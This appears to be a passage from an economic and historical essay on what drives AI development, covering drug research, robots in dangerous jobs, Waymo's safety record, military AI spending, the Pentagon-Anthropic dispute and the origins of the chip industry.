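Drug research may not need the largest models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a genomics model with 200 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that outperformed one with 40 billion. Medicine can therefore influence the direction of specialised research, as AlphaFold shows, without paying for frontier models. Medical AI scribes and chatbots do use general models, but mostly adapt abilities that labs had already developed for other customers.

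Business spending on generative AI grew about 4.7-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that pace, losing all of healthcare's spending would have set the total back by about nine days, or less than three weeks if healthcare's true share were twice as large. This estimate leaves out people who ask ordinary chatbots about their health, because their payments count as consumer subscriptions. Healthcare's share could also grow. Menlo puts American spending on healthcare administration at $740 billion a year, and *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* (Dogum, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that entered biotech that year.

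Medicine is much more prominent in AI companies' public arguments for the technology. Demis Hassabis, who runs both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic, said in 2025 that AI might help end all disease within a decade or so. Dogum, who edits a drug-discovery publication and is optimistic about the technology, is "highly doubtful" that it will cure even most diseases in that time. Such promises might help labs recruit researchers, reassure investors and argue against regulation long before any drug reaches patients. That could make medicine more important to AI development than its spending on AI suggests, but we can't tell how much more from the sales and funding figures.

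## Does the wish to take people out of dangerous work drive development?

Companies that build robots and driverless cars often say that their machines will spare people from danger. In the United States, 5,070 people died at work in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026). The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values preventing one death at $14.2 million, so preventing all 5,070 would be worth about $72 billion a year. The National Safety Council's *Work Safety Introduction* puts the cost of work injuries in 2024 at $181.4 billion. Even if these two figures don't overlap, their sum is about 1.4 percent of the $18 trillion that Mechanize estimated for American wages.

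### What an employer gains by removing a danger

The $14.2 million is the "value of a statistical life", which measures what many people together would pay to avoid a small risk of death to each of them. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

An employer that removes a danger can gain in four ways. It no longer has to offer extra pay for the risk, its insurance gets cheaper, accidents stop interrupting production, and it faces fewer fines and lawsuits. These gains partly replace one another, since workers who expect good compensation after an accident will accept less extra pay. A machine pays for itself if

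risk pay + insurance + stoppages + liability + wages saved ≥ yearly cost of the machine

If workers know the risks and bargain accordingly, the value of a statistical life roughly shows what the safety terms are worth. The table applies that value to 2024 death rates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*, and uses an assumed cost of $70,000 a year per worker in every job.

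| Job | Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers | Yearly value of removing the risk, per worker | Share of labour cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All jobs | 3.3 | $470 | 0.7% |
| Truck and delivery drivers | 25.7 | $3,650 | 5% |
| Underground mining machine operators | 35.6 | $5,060 | 7% |
| Logging workers | 110.4 | $15,680 | 22% |

Suppose a remote-controlled machine costs $12,000 a year and lets someone do the same job from a safe distance. It saves no wages, so the value of the added safety has to cover the whole cost, and in this table it does only for loggers. A $50,000 machine that replaces the worker would pay for itself for every job in the table, even if the job carried no risk. For safety to be worth as much as the labour, about 490 of every 100,000 workers would have to die on the job each year, more than four times the rate in logging.

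The table leaves out nonfatal injuries. The National Safety Council's total comes to about $1,100 per worker, which would raise the figure for an average job to a little over 2 percent of labour cost.

### Mines, nuclear sites, bombs and fires

Driverless trucks in open-pit mines are probably the largest market for robots in hazardous work. The data company GlobalData counted about 2,080 of them in mid-2024. A truck that runs day and night needs about four drivers. If each driver costs $120,000 a year, a driverless truck saves $480,000 a year in labour. Removing the risk of death to those four people is worth about $20,000, assuming the death rate for underground machine operators. The mining company Rio Tinto reported in 2017 that each of its driverless trucks had worked about 700 hours more than an ordinary one over the previous year, at 15 percent lower cost. It also reported that the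 trucks had injured nobody, but the savings alone would have justified buying them.

Nuclear clean-up is different because the law limits how much radiation a worker may receive, and close to melted fuel a person could die within minutes. Safety alone can justify a robot there, since no employer could hire a person to do the job. But these sites don't need many robots. Britain's National Audit Office put the cost of cleaning up the Sellafield site at £136 billion in 2024. Sellafield's robots include Spot, a four-legged machine that went on sale for $74,500 in 2020, so a hundred would have cost about $7.5 million.

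Police forces and armies buy bomb-disposal robots to keep people away from explosives, and operators usually steer them from a distance. The American company iRobot sold the business that made its bomb-disposal robots for up to $45 million in 2016 and concentrated on vacuum cleaners. The sensor maker FLIR bought the business for $385 million in 2019.

Los Angeles bought a firefighting robot for $272,000 in 2020. Each year, 4.0 per 100,000 American firefighters die at work, so removing that risk is worth about $570 a year per firefighter. In a department of 100 firefighters, the robot would take almost five years to cover its price even if it prevented every death. It could still be a good purchase if it saved buildings or reduced injuries and smoke exposure.

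### From Fukushima to the DARPA Robotics Challenge

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Workers tried to open vents by hand to relieve pressure in the reactors, but radiation forced some of them back. Hydrogen explosions later wrecked several buildings. Robots first entered the reactor buildings more than a month after the tsunami.

The following year DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, announced a contest for robots that could do what those workers could not. At the finals in California in 2015, 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, turning a valve, cutting through a wall and climbing stairs. The organisers kept interrupting the radio link, so the robots had to do some of the work without instructions. Only three teams finished every task, and many robots fell over. A South Korean team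 won $2 million with a robot that could kneel and roll on wheels.

The contest trained engineers and improved designs, but most of the money that followed came from companies with other uses in mind. Google bought Schaft, which won the 2013 trials, and Boston Dynamics, which had built the Atlas robots that several teams used. It later closed Schaft and sold Boston Dynamics, which now belongs mainly to the carmaker Hyundai. Hyundai plans to use Atlas in a car factory in Georgia from 2028. At Fukushima, a remote-controlled device retrieved the first sample of melted fuel in November 2024, 0.7 grams of an estimated 880 tonnes.

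### Industrial robots and injuries

Industrial robots have not gone mainly to the deadliest jobs. Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, report that the car industry received 81 percent of new industrial robots in the United States between 2004 and 2016, probably because the cost of setting up a robot is easier to recover when the robot repeats one task many times.

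These robots do seem to prevent injuries. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) used injury records that about 80,000 American employers submitted each year from 2005 to 2011. They had no local robot counts, so they estimated each area's exposure to robots from the industries it had in 1990 and the number of robots those industries used nationwide. Something else might have affected both robot use and injuries in American industries, so they also predicted exposure from robot use in nine European countries.

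Areas with 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers, a typical difference in exposure, had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers, a fall of 16 percent. In manufacturing the fall was 28 percent. Injuries that kept people off work did not decline, though some researchers doubt that employers report these reliably.

If manufacturing employs a tenth of an area's workers, these results imply that each robot prevents about 1.3 factory injuries a year. At the $23,000 per injury that Gihleb and colleagues use, that is worth about $30,000 a year, which is substantial for a machine that might cost about $100,000 to install. Wages are probably still the larger saving. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that each robot eliminated about 3.3 American jobs, which would come to $165,000 a year in wages at $50,000 per job. But Altindag and colleagues found no fall in employment between 2004 and 2016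 in the areas with more robots, so the number of jobs lost is uncertain.

People in the same American areas reported 15 percent more days of poor mental health, and deaths related to drugs or alcohol rose by 10.5 percent. Suicides did not clearly change. The result for drug and alcohol deaths is doubtful, because the study's data put them at 391 per 100,000 people a year, which would be nearly half of all American deaths.

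Gihleb and colleagues suspect that people were afraid of losing their jobs. They followed 6,228 Germans between 1994 and 2016 and found that more exposure to robots went with 5 percent less disability and no clear change in satisfaction with work or life. These results fit their explanation, since few German factory workers lost their jobs to robots. In China, Liu, Luo and Seamans (2023), in *Pain or Anxiety?*, found better physical health but more mental stress where workers were more exposed to robots.

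Employers don't receive all the benefit when robots make work safer. Altindag and colleagues estimate that one more robot per 1,000 workers reduces applications for federal disability insurance by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents. That saves the government about $17,000 in future costs for each robot every year, but a factory owner has no financial reason to consider that saving.

### Waymo's safety record

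Road crashes kill nearly 40,000 Americans a year, about eight times as many as die at work, so safety is a much stronger argument for driverless cars than for most robots. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

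Waymo calculated the human rate from police records in the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raised the rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent. The human drivers include drunk people and people in old cars, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo would do against a sober driver in a new car. It also can't show whether Waymo prevents deaths, because the national average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles implies only about three over that distance.

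IIHS, an institute funded by car insurers, reached similar conclusions from about 50 million miles of driving between 2021 and 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes and 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them, though the researchers had to judge which crashes met that standard. In San Francisco the reduction in reportable crashes was only 35 percent.

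Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its recent trouble occurred. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Three cars had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles blocking traffic. The state called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but it stopped freeway rides everywhere. This was the second such halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

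Waymo announced two recalls on November 20 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles and were issued because its vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Regulators can close part of a driverless-taxi company's market over incidents that barely affect its crash rate, so the company has a strong commercial reason to invest in safety even if customers pay nothing extra for it.

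### Safety or the driver's wage?

A taxi driver who costs $25 an hour and covers 15 miles in that time costs about $1.67 million per million miles. Waymo has 3.1 fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, so the safety benefit would equal the driver's wage if preventing each crash were worth about $540,000. The real value may well be lower because many of the injuries are minor, but the benefit to society could still be a sizeable fraction of the wage.

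Waymo's investors have more to gain from saving a driver's wage than from preventing crashes. The company can keep the part of the fare that would have paid a driver, as long as its cars and support staff don't cost more. Much of the benefit from avoiding a crash goes to pedestrians, people in other cars and their insurers.

Automatic emergency braking makes driving safer but still needs a driver. In 2024 American regulators ordered carmakers to fit a stronger version to new cars by 2029. They expected it to save at least 360 lives a year, worth about $5.1 billion at $14.2 million per life, and to cost about $350 million a year. Regulators thought they had to require it even with benefits that large. Waymo, whose cars operate without a human driver, raised $16 billion in a single funding round in February 2026.

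### Robots built on general AI models

Engineers have traditionally programmed industrial robots for one task at a time, which works better in a predictable setting like a car plant than in a forest. Several companies now try to make robots more flexible by starting with a general AI model. In 2023, Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking models trained on pictures and text from the web and training them further on recordings of robots, so that they produced movement commands in the same way as words. RT-2 succeeded in 62 percent of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32 percent for an earlier model trained mainly on robot data.

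Technology companies and venture funds provide much of the money:

- Figure raised more than $1 billion in September 2025, with Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm among its investors.
- Physical Intelligence raised $600 million in November 2025 in a round led by one of Alphabet's investment funds.
- Skild AI raised $1.4 billion in January 2026 in a round led by SoftBank, and Nvidia took part.

Each of these rounds was larger than the price FLIR paid for iRobot's former bomb-disposal business. Figure has said its robots could eliminate "unsafe and undesirable jobs", but one of their first jobs was loading sheet metal at a BMW factory. Physical Intelligence has shown robots folding laundry and clearing tables. Such work is seldom deadly, but many people are employed to do it. If the robots learn to work in unfamiliar places, a logging company may one day be able to buy one that investors paid to develop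 for warehouses.

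## How do military interests push AI development?

The armed forces paid for much of the research that created AI, but they are now small customers compared with the technology companies. Governments also decide which chips a company may export, where it may build a data centre and how strictly to regulate it. Fear of a rival country can influence those decisions even if the military buys nothing.

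### DARPA and the first AI laboratories

The main early sponsor of AI research was the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA. In 1963 it gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million for a computing project that included the university's AI group, and it kept paying about $3 million a year into the 1970s. It also gave large grants to Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. J. C. R. Licklider, who headed the agency's computing office from 1962, preferred to pick good researchers and let them choose their own problems.

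Congress wanted more for its money, so a 1969 law restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military purpose, and DARPA began to ask for results. DARPA spent five years funding work on computer programs to understand speech. By 1976 the best one, from Carnegie Mellon, could recognize about 1,000 words, but speakers had to use a rigid grammar, and DARPA didn't fund a follow-up.

In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in response to a Japanese programme to build intelligent computers. DARPA wanted machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and it promised the Army a driverless vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots and the Navy a system for managing battles. The plan relied on better chips, new computer designs and AI software each being ready when the others needed them, but they weren't. By 1987 the vehicle could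 follow a test road at about 20 kilometres an hour, far from what the Army needed in combat. New managers cut AI research and moved money into fast general-purpose computers. The initiative ended in 1993 after spending about $1 billion, or nearly $3 billion in today's prices. The four largest hyperscalers spent that inflation-adjusted amount about every 30 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

Some of the work proved useful later. The initiative helped fund a Carnegie Mellon van that steered with a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, American forces planned transport with DARPA-funded software called DART. DARPA, which depends on Congress for money and so has good reason to make such claims, said that DART alone had repaid the agency's 30 years of spending on AI.

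In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles should operate without a crew by 2015. To speed up development, DARPA held the Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. The prize in 2004 was $1 million, and the best vehicle got about 7 miles along a 142-mile course. DARPA doubled the prize in 2005, and five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. A Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun won in just under seven hours. The Army missed its 2015 target by a wide margin, but Thrun went on to start the project at Google that became Waymo.

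By 2018, funding for AI was increasingly coming from companies. That year DARPA announced plans to invest more than $2 billion in AI over five years, or about $400 million a year, while Alphabet alone spent $21 billion on research and development. Internet companies also had the data and could pay researchers far more than universities could. They trained their models on chips that Nvidia had developed for video games, whereas the big buyers of early chips had been missile and space programmes.

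### What the Pentagon requests and what Congress provides

In its request for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon gave autonomy its own budget category for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion for it. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, it asked for $58.5 billion for AI, according to the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The government technology site MeriTalk reports that this figure also covers joint command and control, and that $46 billion of it is for a multi-year programme to build the government its own AI computing centres. That programme had received no money in earlier budgets, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*.

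The department also wants $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides this into $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for stopping enemy ones, $13.5 billion for a supply network, $4.5 billion for software and controls that let machines work together, and $4.3 billion for people and training. The software and controls are the part closest to AI research, at only 8 percent of the total. A further $20.6 billion would go to other autonomous and remotely operated systems, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

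Congress probably won't provide most of this money. The office in charge of the drone plan, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and would get $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. But Breaking Defense (2026) reported that only $1 billion of that is in the regular budget. The rest, along with the $46 billion for computing centres, depends on a separate $350 billion bill that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

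Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that Congress was out of time for it, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons*. The Senate Appropriations Committee instead put some of the requested money into its regular bill. Its summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for the working group.

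The next table compares these sums with the capital expenditure that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026, which is $730 billion at the midpoint of their range.

| Military spending on AI | Billions of dollars | Share of the four companies' capex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 contracts with four frontier labs, at their maximum | 0.8 | 0.1% |
| Drones and counter-drone systems in the Senate committee's bill | 6.2 | 0.8% |
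| AI request without the new computing centres | 12.5 | 1.7% |
| Full AI request | 58.5 | 8% |
| Full AI request plus all drones and autonomy | 132.7 | 18% |

The last two rows are too high for a yearly comparison because the computing centres and the drone plan are meant to take several years. If the $46 billion were spread evenly over five years, the AI request would come to about $22 billion a year, or 3 percent of the companies' capex. Classified budgets could add to that. In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent the equivalent of the full $46 billion about every 20 days.

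### What armed forces want from AI

Much of the military demand is for analysis. The Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other reports to help officers find targets and decide what to do about them. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that a US Army unit using Maven needed about 20 people to match a targeting operation that had taken some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The unit did this in exercises, not against a wartime enemy trying to fool the software. The result still helps explain why commanders want Maven, since a side that finds targets faster can strike before the other side moves.

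A $500 million budget line covers projects to automate intelligence reports, maintenance, manufacturing and work that supports cyber operations. The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models. Much of this is office work that a large company might also want to automate.

Drones appeal to commanders because they are cheap enough to lose. The Army asked for $6.1 billion to buy 1,429 Patriot interceptor missiles, or about $4.3 million each. A Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia fires at Ukraine, costs $20,000 to $50,000 by common estimates. One interceptor therefore costs as much as roughly 85 to 210 Shaheds. A defender who relied on such missiles to shoot down drones could run out of money or missiles long before the attacker ran out of drones.

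The third attraction is sparing soldiers, which is worth more to a government than the wages it saves. The research organisation RAND estimated in 2019 that training a fighter pilot cost between $5.6 million and $10.9 million, depending on the aircraft. Voters also care about casualties. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, told reporters that "manned-unmanned teaming is the future of combat", according to DefenseScoop (2026).

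### Contracts with the labs

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. That December it launched GenAI.mil, its AI platform, with Google's Gemini, and later added models from other companies. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for classified networks.

The labs had been moving towards this work for some time. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of employees objected, and promised not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its rules in 2024, and Google dropped its promise in 2025. The contracts are too small to explain these changes by themselves. Anthropic's contract was worth at most about one day of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The labs may have hoped for larger orders, or for influence over how governments use and regulate AI.

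More money goes to companies that build military software around AI than to the AI labs. In August 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir, Maven's main contractor, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Army doesn't have to spend that much, but the limit is 12 times the combined limit of the four labs' contracts.

### Ukraine's drones

The war in Ukraine has led its military to buy AI for drones urgently. Both sides jam radio signals, so a pilot often loses control of a drone in the last few hundred metres. A small AI program can lock on to the target and finish the flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The estimate came largely from people who develop or use the systems, so it may be optimistic.

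If drones cost $500 each and 15 percent hit their targets, each hit costs about $3,300. If AI raises the hit rate to 75 percent, each hit costs about $670, before counting the cost of the AI. An army could therefore pay up to $2,000 per drone for the AI without raising its cost per hit, so even a much smaller improvement would justify a cheap chip and camera.

The war in Ukraine has created strong demand for drone software, but this software doesn't need a frontier model. It has to run on a cheap chip that is lost with the drone, and it only has to recognise a vehicle and steer towards it. Ukraine has also collected millions of hours of drone video, which developers can use to train it. The war has probably advanced small, specialised AI much more than the large general models on which the industry spends most of its money.

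### What China spends

China doesn't publish a military AI budget, so every figure is an estimate. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found 343 AI-related contracts in about 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020. From these they estimated that China's armed forces spent between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year on AI, similar to their estimate for the United States. The records didn't include secret contracts, and the figures are now old.

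A later CSET study found 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. Many of the suppliers were not traditional arms makers, as the Chinese government intended. Its policy of "military-civil fusion" calls for civilian companies and universities to share their technology with the armed forces. In 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used a model from DeepSeek, a private Chinese lab. Because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, the military could use them without paying to develop them.

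China's military may therefore depend on civilian AI at least as much as America's does. This dependence also makes it hard for a foreign government to slow Chinese military AI without slowing Chinese AI in general.

### Export controls, subsidies and permits

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, giving military uses as a main reason. Nvidia designed slower chips that met the limits, and the government then tightened the limits. When the government restricted one of these chips, the H20, in April 2025, Nvidia had to write off $4.5 billion, more than five times the maximum value of the Pentagon's contracts with the four labs.

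DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his problem and that money never had been. That is good evidence that American export controls slowed at least one capable lab. But the controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to use chips more efficiently and to buy from Chinese chipmakers, which might help them later. American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25 percent of the revenue.

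National security also helps to justify subsidies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to encourage companies to make chips in the United States, largely because most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. Intel won up to $3.2 billion under the Act to make chips for the military.

Data centres benefit too. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large ones and told the Pentagon to look for sites on military bases. The Air Force offered land on five bases that October. Nobody has measured how much extra construction such measures cause. But if they raised the four largest hyperscalers' capital spending by a tenth, they would add $73 billion a year, which is more than the Pentagon's AI request.

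The argument behind all these measures is that a rival must not lead. In its budget overview, the Pentagon promises to "win the AI arms race", and the White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Chalmers heard a similar argument at West Point, that if the United States holds back, another country will develop the technology first.

The national security argument for AI development has some force, because an ability such as finding flaws in an enemy's software could give one country an advantage. The argument is also very convenient for AI companies, and can help them even if the military never uses their products. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones couldn't. A court might have allowed American developers to train on this material without considering China.

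### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon wanted those limits gone. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a court opinion:

- In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
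- On February 24 he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept.
- Anthropic refused on February 26.
- On March 3 Hegseth formally decided that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk".
- On March 6 the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what it can do, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Amodei answered that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, and that the law hadn't kept up with AI's ability to combine scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of a person's life. Hegseth had threatened to use a law that can force companies to supply the government. Amodei pointed out that this made little sense alongside the other threat, since one treated Claude as essential and the other as dangerous.

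Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against the government in August. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she called the government's conduct "unlawful retaliation". Lin found no reasonable basis to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a company that criticised them.

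On September 25, the appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in a case about the other power, which comes from a 2018 law on procurement security. Two of the three judges held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The third, Karen Henderson, wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't a supply chain risk under the law. The ruling supports limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), though the judges delayed its effect.

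On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, since the court had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Lin's decision against the other designation remained in force after the September ruling.

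Losing the Pentagon as a customer did Anthropic little visible financial harm. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, even though the dispute covered most of that period. A company that depended on defence contracts could hardly have refused. The Pentagon still had access to AI, because OpenAI announced an agreement covering classified networks within hours of the deadline Anthropic let pass. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass surveillance at home and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Anthropic's refusal therefore affected who supplied the military more than it affected what the military could buy.

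### When security slows research

In December 2026, there were reports that American intelligence officials had asked AI labs to slow down. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration asked the labs to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. One fear was that China might steal the results.

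The labs have confirmed only part of this. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government about them and consulted it on what to disclose. The weaknesses don't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. The statement didn't mention a pause. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026).

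*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the NSA wanted the labs to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. If that report is right, the NSA wasn't asking the labs to give up their cryptographic ability altogether. A code-breaking agency has an obvious use for such research as long as nobody else has it.

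VandeHei also reported that the NSA occasionally slows the release of new models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, security officials can delay a product that customers are ready to pay for. Fear of China speeds up data-centre permits, but it can also slow certain kinds of research when officials worry more about theft than about falling behind.

### Why armed forces adopt AI slowly

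Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, doubts that AI will transform the military as quickly as its supporters expect. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he argued that AI works well in business because business has stable institutions. Companies share standards, keep records and mostly agree on what counts as success. In war, the enemy hides and lies, conditions change, and commanders may disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

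Lindsay had developed this idea with the economist Avi Goldfarb in 2022. They said that a decision requires prediction, which AI can supply if it has good data, and judgment about what matters, which has to come from people. Routine logistics has plenty of data and a clear goal, so the military can automate much of it. Choosing a strategy has neither. Automation is tempting but mistaken when the goal is clear but the data are poor, as when a program trained on one battlefield picks targets on another.

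Plenty of evidence indicates that military adoption is slow. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains of "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies". The Replicator programme was supposed to deliver thousands of cheap drones by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then. The Defense Autonomous Working Group has since absorbed it. The budget process is also slow. About 30 weeks passed between the fiscal 2027 request in April and the Senate committee's bill in November, whereas the median frontier model version on OpenRouter loses three quarters of its market share in 20 weeks.

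Ukraine is the best counterexample, since its drone makers sometimes change a design within weeks. Lindsay could reply that this speed still depends on people and organisations, because soldiers there talk directly to manufacturers and can often choose what to buy. A peacetime army can't get the same result just by ordering the same drones. But slow adoption limits only what the armed forces buy. A government can restrict chip exports or approve a power line before its soldiers have learned to use AI.

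## How have buyers shaped the chips that AI runs on?

A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying many transistors, the electronic switches that do a computer's work. A chipmaker has to pay for a design and a factory before it sells anything, so it mostly makes chips that a large group of customers will buy. The US military and space programmes were the first such group, followed by makers of calculators and computers, and then by people who played video games. The graphics chips made for games turned out to suit neural networks. Today the biggest customers are companies that build and run AI, and Nvidia designs its best products for them.

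### Missiles and moon landings

In 1958, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first integrated circuit, a chip that combines several electronic parts in one piece of material. The armed forces didn't pay for his work, which fitted none of the programmes they were funding to shrink electronics, according to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988). But Texas Instruments knew what the military wanted. In *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011), David Mowery, who had criticised demand-pull theories with Rosenberg in 1979, compares the prospect of large military orders to a prize.

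Commercial buyers were wary at first, and IBM decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 computers. In 1962 NASA accepted them for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and soon after the Air Force chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. The table gives Slomovic's figures for American sales, with average prices from John Tilton's 1971 study of the industry.

| Year | Sales of integrated circuits, $ million | Government's share | Average price |
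| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | 79 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% | $2.33 |

The yearly shares are approximate. Mowery reproduces another set of figures that puts the government's share at 55 percent in 1965 and 10 percent by 1978.

According to *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019), the Navy paid $1,000 each for 64 of Kilby's handmade circuits after Eldon Hall, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met Kilby in 1959. The Navy bought them so that Hall could test them for the guidance system of its Polaris missile, but they did not arrive until 1962. By then Hall was working on the Apollo computer, and that year a rival company, Fairchild, delivered 100 chips to his laboratory within days at $43.50 each. The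 first version of the Apollo computer eventually used nearly 200,000 chips, at $20 to $30 each. Laws says Apollo consumed 60 percent of American production in 1963, but this looks high, since all the chips for that first version were worth $4–6 million and the industry sold $16 million of chips that year. By 1965 Minuteman II had become the largest single buyer, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*.

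Military buyers also influenced what the industry made. They needed electronics that worked in extreme heat and cold, which favoured silicon over germanium, then the more common material. They often required a second company that could make the same chip, so firms had to share designs and manufacturing knowledge with competitors.

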